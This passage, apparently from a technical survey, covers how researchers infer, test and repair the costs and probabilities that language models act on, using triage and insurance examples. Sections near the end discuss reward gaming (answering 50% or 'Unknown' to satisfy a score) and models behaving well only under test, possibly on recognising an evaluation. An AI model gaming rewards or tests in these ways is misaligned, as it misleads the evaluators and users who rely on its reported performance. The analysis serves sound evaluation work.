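Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying tasks described earlier. As in their other study of these tasks, each model gave a probability and a decision in response to separate prompts. A model deferred by answering "no" when asked whether it could make a decision.

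They then searched for the losses from a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that made the observed decisions most probable under Helzner's softmax rule, which makes an action more likely the lower its expected loss. They calculated each expected loss from the model's stated probability and fixed the sensitivity at 1. At an 8% chance of illness, the usual triage losses of 10, 1 and 0.5 predict referral 42% of the time, discharge 31% and treatment 27%. If every loss were ten times higher, the predicted referral rate would rise to 94%. The size of the fitted losses therefore partly reflects how consistently the system chooses, so Yamin and colleagues interpret only their ratios.

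Small errors in the stated probabilities had little effect on the ratios. Random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%. A bigger problem is that some models deferred almost every time. If a model always defers, any small enough penalty for deferring explains its behaviour, and its decisions give almost no information about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

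*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* infers models' utilities from their decisions on contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers grouped the offers by how much money the model had and looked for the estimated chance of success above which it accepted. Suppose a model with no money accepts only above 60%. If having nothing has a utility of 0 and having $1 has a utility of 1, owing $1 must have a utility of −1.5, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. The models seemed less averse to risk once they were in debt. A single cost ratio would not capture such a change, so an evaluator should fit the costs separately for each situation a system will face.

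### Stated costs are a poor guide

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models for the relative costs of the three errors, once for each condition in general and again for individual patients. They then calculated how often each model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, first using the stated costs and then the fitted ones.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
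|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Relative to a false alarm, a missed illness was usually worse under the stated costs than under the fitted costs. Asking one of these models about its priorities would therefore mislead a hospital about how the model behaves.

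The table makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The researchers chose the fitted costs to explain the same decisions that they then scored, which gave those costs an advantage over the stated ones. The prompt also asked what the costs "should be" in a system for diagnosing the condition. A doctor could answer that question sensibly and still not follow the answer in practice, so a low score may show that a model doesn't act on its own recommendations rather than that it can't describe what it does. A model that nearly always defers can also get a high score in the last column without weighing anything.

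### Prompts that state the costs

If a system assigns the wrong losses to errors, the obvious fix is to state the principal's loss for each error in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues added these losses to the decision prompt, then fitted the system's losses again to see how much they had changed.

They measured the movement in doublings. If a model originally treats a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt sets the ratio at 8, the target is two doublings away. A new ratio of 4 is halfway there, 16 overshoots by half the distance, and 1 is a move in the wrong direction. They counted a move of 80% to 120% of the distance as on target.

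The ratios usually moved the right way, but the models differed in how they missed:

- GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land on target. It moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.
- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, and moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings.
- Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.
- DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

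The researchers next tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would help. For each model and task, they calculated how far the loss would fall if the model kept its probabilities and adopted the stated costs perfectly. The correlation between the predicted and actual falls was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted after the prompt. Only the first prediction is useful for choosing a repair in advance, because the second requires decisions the model makes after the repair. But the second result suggests that cost prompts work mainly by changing the weights a model puts on errors, and that they help less than expected when the model adopts the wrong weights.

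These models all date from 2025. Cost prompts may work better on the strongest models of 2026, because Smolin and Wilder found that rewording the costs hardly changed those models' cut-offs.

### Prompts that supply a probability

Yamin and colleagues also tried adding a probability to the decision prompt. One version gave a reference probability, which for the two sets of real records came from how often similar patients had the condition. The other gave the model's own estimate from a separate conversation.

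| Model | No added information | Own estimate added | Reference probability added | Costs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

Each figure is the share of decisions that matched the costs fitted to that same prompt. GPT-5 with high reasoning became perfectly consistent after being given a number it had produced itself. Part of the increase may come from removing the random difference between two separate estimates.

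A model can be perfectly consistent and still act on the wrong costs. Adding a probability to the prompt changed the costs that the models acted on. They deferred less, as if deferral had become worse relative to a false alarm. Because of this change, predictions of the benefit of better probabilities failed when they assumed fixed costs. Their correlation with the actual reductions in loss was −0.26, so the prompts tended to help slightly less where the predicted benefit was larger. When the researchers allowed for the new costs, the correlation was 0.75.

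A hospital that supplies a probability should therefore also state its costs and check how many patients the system still refers. The study tested prompts with one or the other but never both, so it doesn't show how well the combination works.

### Telling a model to maximise expected utility

A simpler idea is to tell the model which rule to follow. Helzner tested this on GPT-4o in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*. The model read assessments of several insurance claims and picked one to send to two fraud investigators. The best outcome was that both agreed the claim deserved investigation, and the worst was that neither did. Helzner then repeated the same 100 problems, three times each, at five temperatures, with an extra paragraph telling the model to choose the claim with the highest "probability-weighted utility".

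| Temperature | SEU sensitivity without the instruction | SEU sensitivity with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| 0.3 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.7 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| 1.0 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| 1.5 | 36.0 | 26.3 |

Helzner expected sensitivity to rise, but his estimates of it fell at four of the five temperatures. He puts the probability that the instruction lowered sensitivity on average at about 73%, which is weak evidence. The 90% interval for the average change runs from a rise of 8.7 to a fall of 21.2. If the instruction had no effect, four or more of the five estimates would fall about 19% of the time. The safest conclusion is that the instruction didn't clearly help.

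Helzner suggests that the instruction may have disrupted a judgement the model was already making well, or led it to attempt a calculation it did badly. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had nowhere to write out a calculation, because it doesn't reason before it answers and the prompt asked for only the number of a claim. The prompt also named the rule without giving the probabilities and utilities needed to apply it.

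General instructions to be rational can still help with other tasks. Bini, Cong and colleagues gave language models questions from research on human biases and report that prompting the models to make rational decisions reduced the biases. Such an instruction may not help with every task, so developers should test it on the task they need done.

### Letting a program choose

The third repair takes the final choice away from the model. At the insurance desk, the model would estimate that a claim has a 22% chance of being complex, and a short program would then choose the option with the lower expected cost. At the insurer's usual costs, the program refers the claim. If the insurer lowers the cost of a missed complex claim from 4 to 2, the expected cost of ordinary handling falls to 0.44, below the 0.78 for referral, and the program sends the same claim to ordinary handling without anyone rewriting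 a prompt.

The program always picks the best action for the probability it receives, so it removes the loss from choosing the wrong action. A manager can also easily inspect and correct the costs it uses. But the program can raise the total loss if two errors had been cancelling out, as they did for the system that underestimated a patient's risk but referred the patient anyway.

The developer should ask for the probability in a prompt that doesn't mention costs. How bad a missed illness would be has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, yet mentioning the costs changed the models' answers. When Yamin and colleagues repeated their ordinary question, Llama 4 Scout's probabilities typically differed by 0.10. When they added costs to the prompt, the probabilities differed from the ordinary answers by 0.22. The figures were 0.09 and 0.16 for DeepSeek R1, and the increase was small for GPT-5.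 By the tests in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, an earlier study of the same cases, the probabilities also left out more of what the decisions revealed when the prompt mentioned costs, for every model except Llama.

An early system of this type was DeLLMa, which Ollie Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It broke a decision into steps:

1. A language model listed the unknown factors that mattered and the values each might take.
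2. The model judged how likely each value was, and the system turned these judgements into probabilities.
3. The model ranked sample outcomes in light of the user's goal, and the system fitted a utility function to the rankings.
4. A program computed the expected utility of each action and picked the highest.

Someone can check each step separately, which is an advantage over a single answer with a plausible explanation. The third step is the weakest, because if the model misunderstands what the user wants, the program will calculate the best way to pursue the wrong aim. A company that can state its own costs, as the insurer can, should enter them directly.

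### Programs that direct several agents

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to systems in which many models and tools work on one task. They argue that a separate controller should keep probabilities for the facts that matter to the task, update them by Bayes' rule as messages arrive, and call another tool only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In their view, the models themselves needn't follow probability theory internally.

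They give two reasons for putting the probabilities in the controller. The first is that making a large language model itself fully Bayesian still takes too much computation. The second is that a model's next-word probabilities are a poor substitute for beliefs about the task, since uncertainty about how to phrase an answer can be high when uncertainty about the answer is low, or the reverse.

In one example, a system writes a computer program, and the controller tracks the chance that the code will pass all its tests. Suppose this chance starts at 70%. A reviewing model approves 90% of code that would pass and 40% of code that would fail. The controller can release the code, which costs 10 if the code fails, or have a person check and fix it, which costs 1.

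1. After one approval, the chance of passing is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.12) = 84%. Releasing the code has an expected cost of 1.6, so the controller should pay for the check.
2. After a second approval from an independent reviewer, the chance rises to about 92%. Releasing the code now has an expected cost of about 0.8, so the controller should release it.

If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and always agrees with it, the second approval adds no information, and the chance is still 84%. A controller that treats the reviews as independent will release code that it should have checked. Papamarkou and colleagues name correlated evidence, along with wrong assumptions about how reliable each agent is, as a key limitation. One of their remedies is to give each message less weight. If the controller takes the square root of the evidence from each approval, the result is 84% again. The right discount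 depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes, which the developer has to measure.

The paper argues for a design but doesn't test a finished system. It concedes that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that lacking an explicit controller makes systems perform worse. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) provides some support for having a program do the updating. Current reasoning models mostly gave coherent probabilities within a single conversation, but after a few experiments their probabilities were far from what an exact Bayesian calculation gave with the same evidence. Relying on the models' updates cut the final success rate by at least 30%. In these tests, the models could write only enough text to state their probabilities, and letting them reason narrowed the gap substantially. A real controller would also do worse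 than the exact calculation, because it has to estimate how reliable its evidence is.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

A program can choose only from the list of actions someone has given it. If the list has only discharge, treatment and referral, the program can't order the perfect test from the earlier example, so it will lose an extra 0.30 on every patient with an 8% risk. A language model making its own decision might have suggested the test. The developer can let the model propose actions that aren't on the list and have a person decide whether to add them.

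Incorrect loss values do more damage in a program, which applies them exactly, than in a model that applies them loosely. If a hospital mistakenly enters the loss from a missed illness as 5, the program will wrongly discharge every patient with a risk between 5% and 10%. Loss values can also be right on average but wrong for particular patients. For example, "ill" might cover both a mild infection and a dangerous one, and a program that assigns the same loss to missing either will be too cautious with some patients and not cautious enough with others.

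The least obvious failure occurs when the stated probability leaves out information the model has. For example, the system described earlier gave each of 100 patients a 10% chance of being ill but picked out 20 higher-risk patients to treat. Suppose no specialist is available, and the loss is 10 for a missed illness and 1 for a needless treatment.

| Who chooses | Patients treated | Needless treatments | Missed illnesses | Total loss |
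|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20 | 14 | 4 | 54 |
| A program using the stated 10% | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The 10% is perfectly calibrated and the program's arithmetic is correct, but the repair raises the loss by two thirds. The program can't tell the patients apart, because the information that distinguishes them affects the model's decisions but not its probabilities. A developer who finds this with the sufficiency test can give the program the model's provisional decision as a second input. Past records would show that patients the model would treat have a 30% chance of illness and the others 5%. The program would then make the same choices as the model, for a loss of 54, and could also respond correctly if the hospital's costs changed.

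### Repairing incoherent answers

A program that receives several probabilities must also handle contradictions between them. According to Andrews, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps: Rectifying Vulnerabilities in LLMs through Rationality* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) treats such contradictions as weaknesses that someone could exploit with Dutch books and money pumps.

The usual mathematical repair for incoherent probabilities is to replace them with the nearest coherent set. In the insurance claim example, the answers were 50% for an injury, 40% for a lawyer, 20% for both and 80% for at least one. The first two should have the same total as the last two, but they add up to 90% and the last two to 100%. Raising each of the first two by 2.5 points and lowering each of the last two by the same amount makes both totals 95%, and nobody can make a Dutch book against the new answers.

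Adjusting the model's answers to make them coherent doesn't necessarily improve the decision. For example, the model gave one insurance claim a 22% chance of being complex under one question and an 83% chance of being routine under another. The nearest coherent answers are 19.5% and 80.5%. The insurer refers claims with more than a 20% chance of being complex, so this one now goes to ordinary handling whichever question is asked. That is right if the true figure is 17% and wrong if it is 22%, and the adjustment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues similarly found that removing contradictions from forecasts didn't reliably make them more accurate.

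Repairing a system's preferences can make them consistent but badly wrong. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between pairs of actions for the patient with an 8% risk. It picks referral over treatment 55% of the time, treatment over discharge 90% of the time, and discharge over referral 85% of the time. The smallest change that breaks this cycle is to reverse the weakest preference, referral over treatment. The resulting ranking puts treatment first, discharge second and referral last. It is immune to money pumps, but it is the exact reverse of the hospital's ranking.

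A contradiction may be more useful as a warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each possible case. Some contradictions persisted on particular questions however long the models reasoned, and these were a sign that the answer was wrong. So when answers conflict enough to change the action, the program could look for more evidence or ask a person, if the stakes are high enough to justify it. Andrews mentions a similar forecasting system, in which a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event.

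### Checking a repair

A developer who has tried ten prompts and kept the best one will usually overestimate how good it is, because some of its advantage on the test cases was luck. The developer should therefore settle every detail of the repair, including its prompts, costs and calibration corrections, before running it on new cases.

The new cases should differ from the old ones in ways that matter in practice. If the developer tuned a prompt on cases where a miss was four times as bad as a needless referral, the test should also include ratios of 2 and 9. The system's threshold for referral should then move from 20% to 33% and 10%, respectively. If it stays near 20%, the prompt has only made the system use a fixed threshold. Testing new wordings would also show whether the improvement depends on a particular phrase.

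The main result should be the principal's total loss, including the loss from extra questions, tests and computing time. A consistency score can't replace it, since GPT-5 reached 100% while acting on loss values nobody had chosen for it. Running the old and new systems on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where they choose differently affect the result.

Suppose the two systems agree on 900 of 1,000 patients. The old system discharges the other 100, who each have an 8% chance of illness, and the repaired one refers them. About 8 of them will be ill, so the repair should reduce the loss from 80 to 50. But there is an 18% chance that 5 or fewer will be ill, in which case the repair will appear to have achieved nothing or done harm. If good records exist for similar patients, the evaluator can avoid most of this noise by using them to calculate the expected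 loss. Otherwise the test needs more patients, particularly ones whose treatment the repair would change.

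## Training a model towards the standard

A developer has to apply prompts and outside programs every time the system runs, and each one covers only the decisions someone planned for. Training changes the model's weights, so an improvement can carry over to other decisions. What the model learns depends on what the developer rewards. Researchers have proposed or tried four training signals: copying an ideal reasoner, scoring probabilities against real outcomes, penalising contradictions, and minimising regret.

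### Copying an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) taught models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a simulated user looks at three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then sees which the user chose. The user's preferences stay the same, and the assistant has to infer them from the user's choices.

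There are only 624 possible users, so a short program can reason about them perfectly:

1. It starts by giving every possible user the same probability.
2. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the users who would have made that choice.
3. It recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, given those probabilities.

This program predicts the user's choice correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was right 37% of the time after both one round and five, when guessing would be right 33% of the time, so it was learning almost nothing from the user's choices.

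Qiu and colleagues then trained one copy of Gemma to imitate the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They trained another copy on the flights that users really chose. Both copies saw only flights in training. Here is how often they were right in the final round:

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
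| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The hotel task is much like the flight task, with four features per hotel. The shopping task is a better test, because it uses descriptions of real products and nobody could write an ideal reasoner for it. Performance improved on both, though training directly on shopping data worked better. The advantage of the program's guesses over correct answers also varied, and was only 3 percentage points on shopping for Qwen 2.5, another of the three models.

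The program's guesses teach better than correct answers because they show the decision that the evidence justified, unaffected by luck in what the user happens to pick. Suppose the evidence so far gives a 70% chance that the user will pick flight A and a 30% chance of flight B. In 100 such conversations, the program always recommends A, but the correct answer is B about 30 times. In those conversations, a model trained on correct answers learns to recommend a flight that the evidence counted against. With unlimited examples this would average out, but with limited ones it adds noise to the training.

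Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, estimated the same models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity and worked out which flight would be best given those beliefs. The copy trained on the program's guesses chose about as well as its beliefs allowed. The copy trained on correct answers chose worse, both because its beliefs were less accurate and because it did not make full use of them. Giving it the other copy's beliefs closed only part of the gap.

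The program always recommends a single flight, even when that flight is only slightly better than the next. Models trained to imitate these recommendations were more decisive than the program's probabilities warranted, so a developer who needs calibrated probabilities can't take them directly from a model trained this way.

The teaching program's assumptions matter too. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and choose flights. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The models trained on the program's guesses improved, but they beat the untrained ones only in some model families. They also beat the program, which had wrongly assumed that every set of tastes was equally common and that users never chose carelessly.

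A student can also copy a bad teacher very well. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), models learned to play question-and-answer games from several teachers. The models taught by an ordinary language model predicted their teacher's moves best because those moves were the most predictable, but that teacher solved only 0.2% of one type of puzzle in the turns allowed. A low training loss therefore shows that a student copies its teacher faithfully, but the developer still has to measure how good the decisions are.

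### Scores from real outcomes

For most tasks, nobody can compute the ideal reasoner's answer, but people eventually learn the outcome. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wild guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. It also gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state an answer and a confidence *q*, and added the Brier score to the reward. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

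*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The Brier score is proper, so the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. The table gives the expected reward for three answers to the same question, each with an honest confidence:

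| Answer | Chance it is correct | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Second-best guess | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, the model does best by answering nonsense and saying that the answer is certainly wrong. The logarithmic score has the same problem even when the reward includes correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. With that combined reward, nonsense earns a higher reward on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

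Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. They then tested it on these questions and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
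|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added score removed nearly all of the calibration error on the trained task while barely reducing accuracy. But the model's Brier score there was 0.21, and it would have scored about 0.235 by stating 62% confidence in every answer. So most of the improvement came from lowering its average confidence to the right level, and much less from telling its good answers apart from its bad ones. On other tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averaged 21 percentage points, which is too large for an insurer or a hospital to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right, so its confidences added up to more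 than 100%.

### Learning from forecasts

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used news events as the outcomes. Language models turned about 248,000 articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability for each question.

When Chandak and colleagues used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Guessing would have gained it little, because a best guess with a 5% chance of being correct has an expected reward of only 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues then added another point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525. Stating honest confidence still earned the highest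 expected reward, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

On 302 later questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

The researchers didn't reward consistency, but they measured it with the checks that Paleka and colleagues designed. On average, the profit available to someone trading against the model's contradictions fell by 15%. It fell by 67% on the check that an event can't be more probable than something it implies, but rose by 46% on the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. (The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Training on outcomes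 may remove some contradictions, but a developer can't count on it to remove any particular one.

More than 40% of the training questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. Training the model on the questions without fixing this made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

### Penalties for contradictions

Outcomes can take years to arrive, but a contradiction is visible at once. In a paper that dates from February 2026, Andrews proposed using the tests of coherence as training signals as well as measurements. The developer would:

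1. generate artificial problems, such as related events, shopping budgets or bets on the weather;
2. give the model a fixed role and ask about each problem in several wordings;
3. compute a penalty, such as the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book or the shortfall of a consistency index from 1;
4. subtract the penalty from the model's reward.

Nobody has to supply correct answers to the problems, so the developer can make as many as the available computing power allows. Andrews also suggests having a second model search for problems that expose new contradictions.

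He chose penalties that change smoothly as the answers change. The 2023 index by Echenique, Imai and Saito doesn't change smoothly, because it depends only on how the payoffs rank by size. If a model moves its bets slightly closer to consistency without changing that ranking, the index stays the same and provides no training signal for the improvement.

This is a proposal, and Andrews reports no experiments with it. The nearest evidence comes from tests of related ideas. Andrews says Betz and Richardson made language models more coherent in 2023 by training them on their own output. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP, and it became much better at predicting what consumers buy. That result supports GARP as a description of shoppers, but it doesn't show that training makes a model's own choices more consistent.

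Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, came closer to testing such a penalty. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers come from the model itself, so they give it no new information about the question. If it starts by giving option A a 50% chance, that figure should still average 50% several answers later. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted over about the first five answers before it settled.

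Kim and colleagues trained two models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, without telling them which option was correct. Drift fell sharply in both models, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also tested Llama's calibration before and after training, using three sets of questions and either one or five sample answers in the prompt. Calibration error fell in four of the six comparisons and rose in the other two. They note that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

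### Training on regret

Scoring each answer separately can discourage exploration, because an experiment often makes results worse before it improves them. In the example of the insurer's two letters, every copy of the worse letter looks like a mistake on its own, yet testing both first loses only 4.9 replies over 100 letters, compared with 20 if the better letter is never tried. A reward based on total regret favours the system that experiments.

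Park and colleagues turned this into a training signal called regret-loss. In a simulation, a program adds up the losses from the model's actions and subtracts the total for the best single action. Training adjusts the model to make the difference smaller. Nobody has to label the right action in each round. They prove guarantees about the regret of models trained this way, and show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can become algorithms that learn from results as they arrive.

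Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2, the model that had calculated the right option and then picked another, with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning. After training, it explored more and acted on its calculations more often.

The simulations have to vary. If the second letter is always better in training, a model can reach zero regret by always sending it. The model will then lose 20 replies per 100 when the first letter is better. The method depends on simulation because a real insurer never learns whether a customer would have replied to the letter it didn't send.

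### Satisfying the reward without doing the job

A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the simpler coherence checks, such as the negation check. It also earns a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than a well-informed but overconfident model scores when it gets enough questions wrong. Suppose an insurer uses this model on 100 claims, of which 20 are complex, and refers any claim with more than a 20% chance of being complex. The model gives every claim a 50% chance, so the insurer refers all 100. The 80 needless referrals cost it 80, compared with a cost of 40 for the calibrated system in the earlier example.

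A strong coherence penalty could push a model towards answering 50% to everything. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 and a guaranteed Dutch-book loss of 0.05, and the developer adds the loss to the score with a weight of 2. The model's total penalty is 0.30, and always answering 50% would lower it to 0.25. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that better coherent answers exist close to the model's present ones. But the model may learn to answer 50% first, because that answer is the same for every question and the better ones are not. Adding questions about combinations of events would help, because a model that always answers 50% fails the conditional check.

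Models can also learn the format of the training problems instead of the skill. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of their model on 20,000 yes-or-no forecasting questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones. Before this training, the model scored −0.009 on open-ended questions, on a scale where higher is better and claiming to know nothing scores zero. Training on yes-or-no questions raised this only to 0.004, while training on open-ended ones raised it to 0.086. The open-ended training did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, although a person who got better at one kind of forecasting would expect to improve at the other.

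Extra training can also damage unrelated skills. Damani and colleagues briefly trained one model on written examples about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. On other subjects, this model was the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained without those examples.

A trained model may also behave well only when tested. Problems with stated prices, budgets and payoffs look nothing like an insurance file, so a model could learn to be consistent on them and still contradict itself at work. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because the developer rewarded consistency only on problems of that type. A model that can recognise an evaluation could also do it deliberately. The test scores would look the same in either case, so the evaluator needs to examine decisions from ordinary work. If a system refers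 98 of 100 test claims that it gives a 22% chance of being complex, but only 60 of 100 live claims with the same estimate, the training hasn't carried over to live claims.

### Coherence and bad aims

Suppose a triage system usually acts as if the loss from a missed illness were close to zero, and sometimes as if it were 10, which is the hospital's figure. It therefore discharges 60% of the patients who have a 40% chance of being ill and refers the rest. By the hospital's figures, discharging one of these patients has an expected loss of 4 and referring one has a loss of 0.5, so the average loss is 2.6.

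A coherence penalty rewards the system equally for settling on any single loss function, so the system can pass the coherence test without adopting the hospital's. If it settles on the hospital's loss function, the average loss falls to 0.5. If it settles on its more frequent habit, it discharges everyone in this group and the average loss rises to 4.

Training a model to be coherent can make it more dangerous if its aims are bad. An inconsistent system partly undoes its own work, and it has trouble carrying out a long plan because a later step may serve a different goal from an earlier one. Training for coherence removes that accidental protection. It could also fill the gaps in preferences that some researchers hope will make a system accept shutdown. Coherence does not by itself give a model good aims. Andrews points out that the larger, more coherent models in the study by Mazeika and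 colleagues sometimes had unappealing goals.

On the other hand, a consistent system is easier to understand and correct. An evaluator who tests the torn system on a single patient has a 40% chance of seeing a sensible referral and missing the problem, but the consistently bad system would fail that test. Its decisions also imply a single set of costs, which the evaluator can compare with the hospital's. Andrews makes a similar point about research that fits utility functions to models' choices, which works best when the choices are coherent enough for such a function to exist. Inconsistency also does little to protect patients, since the torn system was already sending most of these patients home.

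The case for coherence is stronger for a triage system than for a capable agent with access to many tools. A triage system has few possible actions, the evaluator can test it across the whole range of risks, and the hospital can correct how heavily it weighs different errors before using it with patients. Nobody can test all of a capable agent's possible actions, and if the agent can recognise a test, it may appear to have different aims during the test from those it acts on elsewhere. A developer of such an agent should look for bad aims before penalising inconsistent preferences. Making the agent's probabilities coherent is less risky than making its preferences coherent, but better beliefs still make a system more effective at whatever it is trying to do.

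### Choosing a signal and deciding when to stop

The signal should match the fault that the evaluator found:

| Fault | Training signal | What to hold out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns too little from new evidence | An ideal reasoner's decisions, on tasks where a program can compute them | New tasks, more features, and people who choose inconsistently |
| Its confidence doesn't match its accuracy | Correctness plus the Brier score | Later events, other subjects and other question formats |
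| Its answers contradict each other | A coherence penalty, always combined with a score from real outcomes | Types of logical relation and wordings that the training never used |
| It stops exploring too soon | Total regret in simulated problems | New option names, numbers of options and success rates |
| It acts on the wrong costs | The principal's loss from each action | Different cost ratios, stated in the prompt |

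The coherence row is the least certain, because nobody has shown that Andrews's penalties improve a language model's decisions. Costs need their own row because neither a coherence penalty nor a score for probabilities gives the model information about what the principal values. Imitation and regret can provide that information, but only if the developer builds the principal's costs into the ideal reasoner or the simulation.

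If a model grades the answers during training, the developer should also use a different model to grade the final test. Chandak and colleagues did this in case their forecaster had learned to exploit the first grader's quirks.

The training signal is a poor guide to when to stop training. Here are invented results for an insurer that trains a system with a coherence penalty and saves a copy at intervals. The costs are averages over several thousand claims left out of training.

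| Copy | Guaranteed loss to a Dutch book | Insurer's cost per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 52 |
| First | 0.020 | 44 |
| Second | 0.008 | 47 |
| Third | 0 | 80 |

The penalty keeps falling with each copy, but the cost starts to rise after the first. By the third copy, the system gives every claim a 50% chance of being complex. The insurer should keep the first copy, even though its answers are still sometimes inconsistent.

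Picking the best of several copies makes the winner look better than it is, just as picking the best of several prompts does, so the developer should choose the copy using one set of claims and measure it once on another. Chandak and colleagues did this, and looked at their test questions only after they had settled every training choice. It also helps to decide in advance how much accuracy on other work the insurer will give up, so that a good result on claims doesn't hide damage elsewhere.

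A program can make the final decision from a model's estimates, so training doesn't have to teach the model to decide well. When Qiu and colleagues asked their trained models to state a user's preferences and had a program use them to pick the flight, the program's recommendations were generally better than the models' own. An insurer could likewise train a model only until its probabilities stop improving, then have a program make the decision using those probabilities and the insurer's costs.
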